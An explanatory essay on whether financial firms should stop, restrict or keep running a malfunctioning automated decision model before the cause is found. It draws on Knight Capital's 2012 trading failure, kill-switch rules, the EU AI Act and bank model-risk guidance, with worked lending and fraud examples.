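# Stopping or running a faulty AI decision system in finance before the cause is known

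## What has to be decided, and with what information

Banks, lenders, brokers and payment firms use automated decision models to approve loans, block payments, route orders and chase overdue debts. These are statistical or AI systems whose output leads to an action on a customer, payment or trade with little or no human review. An incident occurs when such a model is doing harm, or may be, and someone has to respond. The response team can stop the model, restrict it or leave it running. It normally has to choose before anyone has found the root cause, which is the underlying fault that explains the incident and whose repair would prevent a repeat.

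FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, and all but one of the 300 banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). About 76% expected autonomous decisions at scale by 2031, but SAS and Microsoft sell AI software to banks, so that forecast may be too high. AI agents, systems that carry out a chain of actions on their own, play a smaller role than their publicity suggests. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of a British regulators' survey, reports that 80% of respondents deploy agents but only 2% give them broad autonomy. The detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe those firms, not the whole sector, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Still, the model in a lending or payments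 incident is probably a fairly conventional scoring model.

### One decision from input to action

The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), a draft for consultation, divides a model into input, processing and output, and gives a loan-pricing calculator as an example. The calculator takes in the borrower type, loan length, credit score and collateral value, then applies interest-rate grids, spreads and margin formulas to produce a lending rate. The Reserve Bank counts even a spreadsheet as a model once the rate it produces is used in real offers.

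Loan approval adds a step. Suppose a woman applies for $8,000. The software collects her income, her existing debts and her repayment record from a credit bureau. The model uses these to estimate her chance of default, say 4%. A rule compares this estimate with the lender's threshold of 6% and approves the loan, and another program sends the contract without anyone having looked at the file. A fault at any step will affect her application, whether it is wrong debts from the bureau, a bad estimate from the model, or a threshold mistyped as 16%.

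Regulators define "model" differently. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers complex methods that turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as simple fixed rules, so a bare threshold would probably fall outside it. The Reserve Bank of India includes decision rules and interfaces. The wider definition is more useful to a response team because the customer receives the same decision whichever part failed.

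Fraud screening works the same way, except that the score is the estimated chance that a payment is fraudulent, and the firm blocks or holds payments that score above the threshold. In trading, the output is an order with a size, a price and a venue, and hard limits on size or price serve as the threshold. The order leaves within a fraction of a second, which is how Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. In collections, a model ranks overdue accounts and picks the next step for each, such as a text message, a call or a referral to an agency. US bankers in a Wolters Kluwer survey most often named lending (33%), then collections (30%), as the area where agentic AI without enough human control carried the greatest risk, according to American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

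These uses also differ in outcome delay, the time before anyone knows whether a decision was right. A trader can see a bad fill almost at once. A customer whose card the bank has wrongly blocked may call within minutes. A loan default takes months to appear.

### Symptom, containment, diagnosis, repair

People in the middle of an incident tend to confuse symptom, containment, diagnosis and repair. The symptom is whatever looks wrong. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter for engineers who run large computer systems, says a problem report should state the expected behaviour, the actual behaviour and, if possible, how to reproduce it. Containment limits further harm but may not repair anything. Diagnosis looks for the root cause, and repair removes it. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute,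 also separates these steps and adds recovery, which means returning to normal service and checking that the restored system works.

Containment can come before diagnosis because it acts on the model's effects. A lender can hold every new contract in a queue without knowing why the model approved it. Google tells its engineers to resist the instinct to find the cause first in a major outage, just as pilots learn to fly the aeroplane before they troubleshoot it. If a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the system can be better than letting it run while people investigate. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets a standard that a firm can test: staff can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, whatever they know about the cause. In a post on its security blog, Microsoft has the investigation run in parallel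 with containment.

For some systems, a team that waits to find the cause before deciding might never find it. When a bank's value-at-risk model (an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose) fails its tests, risk managers can trace the failure to a component such as a stale series of prices. *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*, an essay by a former regulator, argues that failures in large language models cannot be traced to components in this way. Microsoft also warns that bad behaviour can emerge from training data, later tuning and user context together, in which case an investigation narrows the contributing factors but never isolates one defect.

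This advice may not fully carry over to a lender. Google was writing about outages and NIST about cyberattacks, and in both cases people usually agree on what "working" looks like. When a lender's approval rate changes, there may be nothing wrong with its model. NIST's procedure has responders verify that an incident has occurred before they decide how urgent it is.

Containment also affects what the team can find out later. NIST describes a trade-off between quick recovery and a more thorough investigation, and Google reminds engineers to save logs while they stop the damage. A containment step can also help test for the cause. If the lender returns to last week's version and approvals fall back within the hour, the new version is the most likely cause. If approvals stay high, the cause is more likely to be the data or the applicants. This only works if the team changes one thing at a time,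 because a team that rolls back and tightens the threshold together may well bring approvals down without knowing which step did it.

### The options between fully on and fully off

If the model is turned off, a fallback has to make the decisions instead. This can be staff (a manual fallback), fixed rules or an earlier model. The options differ mainly in how much of the work they hand to the fallback.

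| Option | What changes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | The model leaves use entirely, at once | A working switch, and a fallback that can take every case or customers who can wait |
| Rollback | An earlier version of the model or its software decides | The fault arrived with the newer version |
| Changed threshold | The same scores meet a stricter or looser cut-off | The scores still rank customers in roughly the right order |
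| Lower volume | The model decides fewer cases an hour; the rest wait or go to the fallback | Cases that can wait, or spare fallback capacity |
| Exclusion | The model stops deciding for one product or customer group | Some idea of where the harm lies |
| Human review of outputs | The model proposes and staff confirm before anything happens | Enough staff, and staff willing to overrule the model |
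| Running without acting | The model keeps scoring live cases while the fallback decides them | A full fallback, as with a hard stop |

The device that carries out a hard stop is often called a kill switch. In the survey that IT-Online reported, 42% of banks lacked defined kill switches for models that cross preset limits. Wolters Kluwer asked bankers in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared; 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker's headline adds the two together to get 72%, so that figure is not the share of banks without a kill switch.

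A firm that can shut off a model still has to decide when to do so. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker that pulling a model out of payments, fraud screening or collections without a fallback is itself an operational incident. He recommends first throttling the model, then constraining it, then putting a human in the loop, and only then stopping it fully. The Reserve Bank of India asks for both a means to override, suspend or deactivate an AI model and a fallback for when the model is unavailable or degraded.

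The milder options are compensating controls, meaning added limits, checks or adjustments that let a doubtful model stay in use. Bankers know them from ordinary model management. When a model no longer performs as expected, the Federal Reserve suggests overlays (adjustments to the model's output), changes to the model or redevelopment. For a model used before validation is complete, it mentions limits on use and closer monitoring.

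Each of them can fail. Changing the threshold is the most tempting, since it takes a minute and makes the symptom disappear. If the data on existing debts is missing and the model treats everyone as debt-free, the lender can tighten the threshold until approvals return to their usual level. But it will approve the wrong people, because the scores no longer separate heavy borrowers from light ones. Human review is hard to sustain when there are too many cases. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent was unlikely to be realistic, as Euronext reported. A scoring model that handles many cases a minute raises the same difficulty.

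In shadow mode, the model keeps running but the firm doesn't act on its output. This protects customers as well as a hard stop does if the firm has a sound fallback, but it doesn't help a firm that has no fallback. Shadow mode also lets the team keep collecting evidence by comparing the model's output with the fallback's.

### A lender's morning

The running example is a lender's model that decides 1,200 applications an hour and normally approves 40% of them, or 480. One morning the approval rate jumps to 55%, or 660 an hour, which is 180 more than usual. Nobody knows whether the model, its data or the applicants changed.

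A change in the model could be a new version, an altered threshold or an update by an outside supplier. A change in the data could be the missing debts described above. In both cases, many of the extra approvals are likely to be mistakes. If the applicants changed, whether the extra approvals are mistakes depends on how they changed. A competitor may have closed, leading many of its sound borrowers to apply here. The 55% approval rate would then be correct, and stopping the model would turn good customers away. Or fraudsters may have worked out what a successful application looks like.

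Five minutes after the alert, the team has seen about 100 new applications. If 55 of them pass where 40 would be normal, chance alone would produce a result that high fewer than two times in a thousand, assuming that the applicants are independent of one another and the normal rate is steady through the day. The jump is weaker evidence if the team checks every five-minute window around the clock, because it then checks 288 windows a day and would see a jump that large about every second day with nothing wrong.

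The team can also read the change log in five minutes. Google observes that working systems tend to keep working until something disturbs them, so a recent release or configuration change is a good place to start. A release at 8:55 followed by a jump at 9:00 suggests a connection, though many other things happen at 9:00 that could have caused the jump. The team can also check whether its switch works and whether the fallback is ready.

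All this assumes an alert came promptly. Only 19% of the banks in IT-Online's report had real-time monitoring for drift, in which a model or its data departs gradually or suddenly from what the bank expects. Meghji, in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, suggests asking how a firm would know today, rather than in a quarterly review, that a system was behaving abnormally. A lender without such monitoring may not start responding until days after the fault began.

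After an hour, the team can rule out chance. With 1,200 applications, ordinary variation in the number of approvals is about 17 either way, and the excess is 180. The team can break the rise down by product, region and sales channel, which may show where an exclusion would work. It can also run a replay, probably the most informative test available that morning. Staff put several hundred of last month's applications through the live system, using the inputs the model originally received. If the scores differ from last month's, the model or its software has changed. If the scores match but more applications pass, someone has moved the threshold. If scores and decisions both match, the incoming data has probably changed.

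To tell bad data from a change in who is applying, staff can then pull twenty of the morning's approvals and compare the debts the model received with those in the credit bureau's reports. Google warns that a test can mislead when it doesn't follow the same path as the live system. Replaying stored inputs has this weakness because it skips the live data feed, so a clean result doesn't show that the feed is working.

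By the end of a day, the lender may well have found the root cause. Up to 28,800 applications will have come in by then if the pace holds overnight. Staff will have read a few hundred files, the bureau and any outside supplier will have had time to answer, and the marketing department will be able to say whether it launched a campaign. If the cause is still unknown, there will at least be fewer possible causes to check.

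After a day, nobody can know whether the extra borrowers will repay. The Federal Reserve describes outcomes analysis, the comparison of a model's outputs with what later happened, as a core part of checking a model, and these loans have no outcomes yet. A day of good work can show that the model runs as its builders intended, but not that the lending is sound. Concept drift, a change in how applicants' characteristics relate to repayment, can occur without changing the approval rate, since the same inputs still produce the same scores.

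The team should keep what it knows apart from what it suspects, as Microsoft advises. It should record both in a decision log at the time, along with what people chose, who chose it and why. The team still has to decide whether to stop the model while it gathers evidence. The harm from delay is whatever a faulty model does between the first warning and containment. Stopping a sound model also harms the customers it would have served well.

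Neither side can prove its case five minutes into an incident, and often not after an hour, so much depends on what the firm does by default. People who would stop the model first and diagnose later want evidence that it is safe from those who would keep it running, while people who would keep it running under added controls want those who would stop it to produce the evidence. The remaining view is that the firm should reduce the model's role in stages, each set off by a trigger (a condition agreed in advance), and that who has to produce the evidence should depend on the stage.

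## The case for stopping first and diagnosing afterwards

People who hold this view point out that a faulty model keeps acting while staff investigate it. If the jump in the lender's approvals is a mistake, the model makes three more bad loans every minute while the team reads the change log. A firm that has tested its switch knows how long a stop takes, but nobody can say in advance whether finding the cause will take ten minutes or a week.

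A team also doesn't need to know the cause of a fault to stop the harm. Holding the contracts works whether the credit bureau reported wrong debts, the new version is faulty or someone mistyped a threshold, while a repair only helps if the team has guessed the cause correctly.

Supporters of stopping first also think that leaving a faulty model running is a worse mistake than stopping a sound one. A team can see what a stop is costing and end it, but it can't put a limit on the harm from a faulty model while it doesn't know what the fault is or how far it reaches. Supporters therefore put the burden of proof on whoever would keep the model running, and they accept that they will sometimes stop a sound one. Their best evidence comes from share trading.

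### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker-dealer that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed Knight's failure of 1 August 2012 in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

The failure occurred in SMARS, an order router that split each customer's order (the "parent" order) into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues. SMARS had once included a feature called Power Peg, which used a counter to add up the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't test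 whether Power Peg would still stop when a parent order was filled.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code for SMARS to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had previously switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, which still had Power Peg. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

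The first signs were emails that an internal system began sending at about 8:01 on 1 August. They referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them to a group of staff before trading began at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg. The counter no longer worked, so the server kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it didn't pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million executions in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares.

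Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had never meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own in another 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which is more than the often-quoted $440 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

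Senior staff could see at the open that something was wrong, because a large volume of positions was building up in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the account's $2 million limit almost immediately, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, and its reports fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where these had come from.

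Knight also had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, which searched for the fault while the router kept sending millions of orders. The SEC concluded that Knight should have given its technology staff clear instructions on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system".

People who favour stopping first see this case as close to proof. Soon after the open, Knight's staff knew that the firm was acquiring enormous positions that nobody had asked for. They didn't know why, but they could have disconnected the router without knowing. If the positions grew at a steady pace, disconnecting it after ten minutes would have left Knight with less than a quarter of them and a loss of perhaps $100 million. This figure is rough because the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions.

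However, the SEC's finding asks only for guidance on when to disconnect, which a firm could provide by setting a trigger in advance. The SEC doesn't say at what minute Knight should have acted. Knight is also an extreme case. Regulators publish orders about disasters, but there is no public record of brokers that disconnected a router, lost a morning's business and found nothing wrong. Knight's losses show how much a late stop can cost, but without such a record we can't tell how often an early one would be a mistake.

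### What the trading rules require

The SEC brought its case under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it had adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, including those that let customers trade through their access. The case was the SEC's first under the rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

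Under the rule, a firm's controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block erroneous orders, meaning those outside set limits on price or size and those that appear to duplicate others. A firm can block all of these without knowing what caused them. The SEC said Knight lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison would have shown 212 orders going in and millions coming out, even if no one knew why.

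Knight had a control that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It didn't help here because it let through orders at ordinary prices and didn't apply to orders received before the open for the opening auction, such as the 212. One trading group at Knight had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, so the firm already knew how to build an automatic stop, but it hadn't built one for its router.

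The rule, as the order describes it, does not mention a kill switch. The SEC treated guidance on disconnecting as part of the general duty to manage the risks of market access. The law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so brokers had to learn its scope from the order. The firm's list of Knight's failings included the lack of controls to halt a system that was behaving abnormally.

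Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the standard for investment firms that trade by algorithm, requires "kill functionality". In an emergency, a firm must be able to immediately cancel some or all of its unexecuted orders at trading venues. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise it could only cancel everything.

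Firms asked whether kill functionality meant one physical button for all their systems. In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, answered no: a firm can combine switches and procedures as long as a single decision can withdraw all its orders or any subset of them at once. ESMA gave the example of a button at the top of a unified system, used with "adequate and gradual procedures" to limit the risk of disorderly markets.

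Cancelling unexecuted orders would have done little for Knight, because the harm came from orders that had already become trades. Other articles of the regulation deal with that kind of failure. Article 16 requires alerts within five seconds of the event. Article 17 requires firms to check their exposure continuously and respond when a control trips, if necessary by shutting the algorithm down. Article 15 requires a limit on repeated executions, after which the system disables itself until a designated staff member turns it back on.

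That limit on repeated executions is the purest example of stopping first and diagnosing afterwards. When the count reaches the limit, the system stops without anyone having to make a judgement under pressure, and it stays off until a person decides to restart it. This works because repeated executions are easy to count and a trading firm can decide in advance how many are too many. A lender would find it harder to set an equivalent limit, since a 55% approval rate may be correct.

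### The duty to suspend in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act extends a duty to stop beyond trading. Article 26 sets out what "deployers" of high-risk systems must do, meaning the firms that use the systems rather than the "providers" that supply them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but excludes detecting financial fraud, so Article 26 probably covers the lender's approval model and probably doesn't cover a bank's fraud filter.

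The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to act when it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may lead to a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as defined in Article 79. The deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and it "shall suspend the use of that system". The words "reason to consider" and "may" set a low standard of evidence. The provision doesn't require the deployer to find the root cause first, and it doesn't mention milder steps such as changing a threshold or adding human review.

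Even so, the duty to suspend would not settle most incidents at a lender. If the model starts rejecting far more applicants from one ethnic group, that is plainly a possible risk to fundamental rights, and the lender would have to suspend the model even without knowing the cause. If the model approves too many people, the harm may be mainly the lender's own losses, which Article 79 doesn't cover. The duty also refers to use "in accordance with the instructions", so a threshold that someone at the lender mistyped may fall outside it, while a flaw in the supplier's model would fall within it. A team that doesn't know the cause may therefore not know for certain whether the law requires it to stop.

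The Act gives banks a limited concession. If a financial institution follows the governance rules in EU financial services law, the Act treats "the monitoring obligation" in Article 26(5) as fulfilled. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, describes the article's special treatment of financial institutions as covering monitoring and logging. Read plainly, this means a bank can rely on its existing rules for monitoring the model but must still suspend it when the condition is met. A bank could argue that "monitoring obligation" refers to the whole paragraph, but that reading would be strained because the sentence names only one of several duties.

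None of these obligations bind lenders yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. The European Commission now gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the high-risk uses on the Act's list. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, that date applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the duties of deployers. Systems already on the market by then may benefit from a grace period, whose scope the regulation also clarified, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

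### What reliability engineers do in an outage

Engineers who run large online services reached a similar position through experience, usually called "mitigate first". The options Google gives its engineers for a major outage include diverting traffic to equipment that still works, dropping traffic altogether and disabling parts of the system to reduce the load.

*Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020), published jointly by O'Reilly and Google, gives the fullest argument. A generic mitigation is an action that helps in many kinds of outage, and its most important property is that engineers can use it before they fully understand what went wrong. Mace argues that users suffer for less time if the engineer mitigates as soon as the alert arrives and investigates afterwards than if the engineer looks for the perfect fix first. She recommends that teams judge themselves by how quickly they mitigate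 rather than how quickly they fix. She argues that it is very hard to make people understand faults faster, because a team that could find its problems easily would mostly not have caused them.

Her examples include returning to an earlier version, moving traffic elsewhere, blocking a troublesome user and quarantining part of the workload. Google also tells its engineers to identify a "big red button" before they make a risky change, which is a simple action that undoes the change or shuts down whatever is happening. An engineer there once narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a bad change could spread from it.

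In 2026 Microsoft applied the same approach to AI systems and argued that AI strengthens the case for it. An engineer can repeat the input that caused an ordinary bug to prove that the bug is fixed. A generative model may answer the same input differently tomorrow, so one clean test proves little, and a team that insists on proof before acting could wait a long time. Microsoft therefore divides the response into three steps. In the first hour the team reduces the active harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next day it looks for related cases and widens those measures. Last, it repairs the source, which can take days or weeks. After each step the team watches the system for a period, and Microsoft wants the team to agree in advance on what would end that period.

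This part of the argument only partly applies to finance. A conventional scoring model normally gives the same score to the same inputs, so a lender can replay last month's applications and learn something definite. An hour is also far too long to wait in trading. Knight lost its money in 45 minutes, so a broker that met Microsoft's standard of one containment action within 60 minutes could have lost just as much.

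A bigger problem is that "mitigate first" does not mean "stop first". Google's instruction is to make the system work as well as it can under the circumstances, and a full shutdown is one option among several. Mace compares cutting the power to a data centre with curing a cold by guillotine. Microsoft's examples of containment include throttling access as well as disabling a feature. It says that raising an alarm unnecessarily does little harm, which is true of a phone call to a manager but not of closing a payments system. These engineers' advice is therefore good evidence for acting before the cause is known, but much weaker evidence that the action should be a hard stop.

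### Knight's rollback

Knight's staff acted before they knew the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. Customer orders kept arriving with the flag set, and in the old code now running on those servers, that flag activated Power Peg. The seven servers therefore began to do what the eighth had been doing since the market opened.

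Knight had changed both the code and the meaning of the flag. Staff restored the earlier code but kept the flag's new meaning, which put the whole router in the condition that had caused the failure on one server. Their choice was understandable, because the trouble began on the first morning the new code was in use, and engineers normally suspect the latest change. Returning to the earlier version is also the generic mitigation that Mace calls probably the most common.

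An opponent of stopping first can fairly argue that if people who don't understand a fault can turn one bad server into eight, perhaps they should leave the system alone until they understand it. Mace herself warns that far too many teams believe they have a safe rollback and find out during an outage that they don't.

Defenders of stopping first reply that disconnecting a system is different from altering it. Removing the new code could help only if that code was causing the fault, so it was a repair based on an unproven theory. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, because a router with no connection to the market can't send orders there. Of the options set out earlier, Knight chose a rollback when it needed a hard stop. On this account, the mistake supports stopping first, because staff went wrong by trying to fix the fault before they had stopped the harm.

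The reply seems right for Knight. It also yields a practical rule for the first minutes of an incident, which is to prefer an action whose effect doesn't depend on the cause, such as holding the lender's contracts in a queue, over one whose effect does, such as going back to last week's model.

### Where the reply fails

Disconnecting does take some diagnosis, because the team has to know what to disconnect. Knight's staff saw positions piling up in an account that several systems fed, and they couldn't quickly identify the source. They could have cut off the entire firm without knowing the source, but that would have interrupted roughly ten times as much business, since SMARS handled about 1% or more of trading in listed US shares and Knight as a whole about 10%. Mace accepts some need for diagnosis when she says that engineers must at least understand what kind of failure they are facing.

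A stop also doesn't undo what the system has already done. If Knight had disconnected after ten minutes, it would still have held a very large number of unwanted shares, with prices moving against it or in its favour. Under Article 14 of the EU's trading standard, a firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and it must have other arrangements for managing its outstanding orders and positions. If the algorithm was hedging, or offsetting the risk of the firm's other trades, stopping it leaves those trades exposed.

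The most serious weakness is that "off" isn't neutral for every model. When an order router stops, no orders go out, and for most firms that is safe for a while. A fraud model, however, screens payments that customers are making now. If the bank turns it off, the bank must either let those payments through without that protection or block them all. To justify the stop, the bank still needs a theory that the fallback will do less harm than the model. If the fallback is an earlier version of the model, the hard stop is a rollback and carries the same risk that Knight took.

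The fallback can also share the fault. Suppose the lender's approvals rose because the credit bureau's feed stopped including existing debts. If the lender replaces the model with fixed rules that use the same feed, it will still approve the same overstretched borrowers. Mace describes the equivalent in computing, where an engineer moves traffic away from a machine with errors, then sees the same errors half an hour later when the next machine receives the faulty release.

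The lender can avoid this by temporarily pausing all decisions. If it holds every contract until staff have run the replay and compared some files with the bureau's reports, no bad loan goes out, whatever the cause. Meanwhile, about 480 ordinary borrowers an hour wait for an answer they would normally get at once. A two-hour wait does little harm to an applicant who doesn't need the loan until next week, so the case for stopping first is strong there. It is weaker for more urgent decisions, and it mostly disappears for a card payment at a till, because a delayed answer there amounts to a refusal.

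The firm also needs a switch that works. Mace says that mitigations nobody uses will fail when someone needs them, and that engineers can't know all the side effects of a mitigation until they have used it for real. She recommends regular drills. A lender could hold its contracts for ten minutes on a quiet afternoon and check that the queue fills, nothing goes out by another route, and the held contracts are released correctly afterwards. Without such a test, the team would be relying in an emergency on an unchecked belief about its own systems, as Knight's staff did when they removed the new code.

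## The case for keeping the model running under added controls

Suppose a bank's fraud model screens 100,000 card payments an hour, of which 100 are thefts. It normally blocks 300 payments an hour, 80 of them thefts and 220 honest purchases. One morning it starts blocking 1,000 an hour. It still catches 80 thefts an hour, so it also blocks 920 honest purchases.

If the bank switches the model off and lets payments through, the 920 customers can pay, but so can the 80 thieves. At $500 a theft, criminals take an extra $40,000 an hour, or about $43 for each customer the stop helps. A wrong refusal probably does less than $43 of harm to someone with a second card, and more to someone stranded at a petrol station at night. Thefts may also rise above 100 an hour once criminals notice that stolen cards have started to work.

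The bank can do better than either by texting each blocked customer and releasing the payment when the customer confirms it. Most of the 920 would lose a minute, and most thieves would fail because they have the card details but not the phone. This is a compensating control, which people who would keep a doubtful model running usually have in mind.

Supporters of keeping the model running argue that stopping it also disrupts service and harms people. They want the team to compare the suspect model with its actual replacement, not with a perfect model. A lending model that has started to make mistakes may still choose borrowers better than a set of fixed rules, or than staff who have never had to handle 1,200 applications an hour. Many alarms are also false. The lender's five-minute check would raise a false alarm about every second day, and if the lender stopped its model for two hours each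 time, about 175,000 ordinary borrowers a year would wait for no reason.

This section examines continued use with limits, because hardly anyone argues that a firm should leave a model alone until it is certain of the cause. Even Meghji, who calls the kill switch itself a risk, keeps a full stop as the last resort. The regulators who accept continued use mostly attach limits to it.

The fraud example assumes the model still catches 80 thefts. If the fault means it now catches only 10, switching it off costs $5,000 an hour in thefts and frees 990 customers, at about $5 each. There is then little case for keeping the model running. The team can quickly estimate how many thefts the model still catches by running last month's confirmed thefts through the live system and counting how many it blocks, although this test would miss a fault in the live data feed.

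### How bank supervisors treat a failing model

Banks have long used models known to be imperfect. The main US guidance on these models was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter of April 2011. The Federal Reserve developed it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

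In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve describes models as simplified representations of real relationships. It warns that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, which checks that a model performs as expected and identifies its limits. If every model is somewhat wrong, an error alone isn't enough reason to withdraw one. The bank has to judge how large the error is and whether it can allow for it.

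The agencies list overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as remedies for a model that no longer performs as expected, but not withdrawal. That list comes from a passage on ongoing monitoring, in which a bank checks its models as products, customers and markets change. The agencies weren't addressing a model that has suddenly gone wrong, and it would be a stretch to read the passage as advice to keep such a model running.

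The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, covers underperforming models in its *Model risk management principles for banks*. A bank that finds significant errors, or expects a significant breach of its performance limits, should consider permitting the model's use "only under strict controls or mitigants". It should also consider limiting the model's use, for instance by ruling out specific purposes. In *PS6/23*, a policy statement on the principles, the PRA said it had changed the text to acknowledge that model adjustments are an important risk management tool.

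These principles took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, according to the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023). At those banks, they cover every model that informs business decisions, including models bought from suppliers. A small lender may lack this permission and so fall outside them.

### An overlay in figures

An overlay adjusts a model's output to allow for something the model doesn't capture, without changing the model. Suppose the lender notices that borrowers who arrive through a new price-comparison site fall behind more often than the model predicts, so it adds 2.5 percentage points to the estimated chance of default for everyone from that site. The woman who applied for $8,000 had an estimate of 4%, below the 6% threshold. If she came through the site, her estimate rises to 6.5% and the lender turns her down, whereas a branch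 application would stay at 4% and be approved.

The overlay also raises the lender's expected losses. Among 200 borrowers from the site with loans of $8,000 each and an average estimate of 4%, the model predicts 8 defaults, which would lose the lender $64,000 if it recovers nothing from defaulters. The overlay raises the average estimate to 6.5%, which means 13 defaults and a loss of $104,000. If the lender still lends to some of these people, it can charge them more or set more money aside. Changing the threshold wouldn't do this, because it changes who gets a loan but not the estimates. The PRA wants banks to report results both with and without the adjustment, so that anyone relying on the 6.5% can see that people added 2.5 points to the model's estimate.

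Overlays suit weaknesses that the bank already understands, so they are a poor tool for the first hours of an incident. The lender in this example arrived at 2.5 points by watching how borrowers repaid, but the lender whose approvals jumped to 55% this morning has no repayments to watch. If the credit bureau's feed has dropped existing debts, the right correction is large for heavy borrowers and zero for people with no debts, so a single figure will be wrong for most applicants. If fraudsters have learned what a successful application looks like, they may respond to an extra 2.5 points by submitting slightly better applications. The PRA also expects an independent review of each adjustment to include a root cause analysis, which a team can't supply in the first hour of an incident.

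While the cause is unknown, limits on what the model may do are more useful because they work whatever the cause, but the choice of limit makes a large difference. Capping approvals at the normal 480 an hour and queuing the rest could still let many mistakes through. If all 180 extra approvals are mistakes and they are evenly mixed in with the good ones, about 131 of the 480 approved each hour will be mistakes.

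A cap on loan size works better. Without one, 180 mistaken loans of $8,000 put $1.44 million at risk every hour. If the model may approve only loans of up to $2,000 and staff review larger ones, the same 180 mistakes put at most $360,000 at risk, and applicants for small loans still get an immediate answer. The lender accepts a known maximum loss to keep part of the service open. This answers the objection that nobody can limit the harm from a faulty model before finding the fault, but only for financial losses. If the model has started rejecting applicants from one ethnic group, the cap doesn't help them.

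### What SR 26-2 leaves to the bank

The American guidance isn't binding, so a bank can't treat it as permission to keep a doubtful model running or as an order to stop it. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the guidance to national banks, that non-compliance would not lead to supervisory criticism. This was a deliberate change from earlier practice. The law firm Davis Polk notes that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law.

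The agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that kept approving loans with a model it knew to be broken could therefore still face action, but an examiner would have to show that the practice was unsafe, not just that it departed from SR 26-2. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

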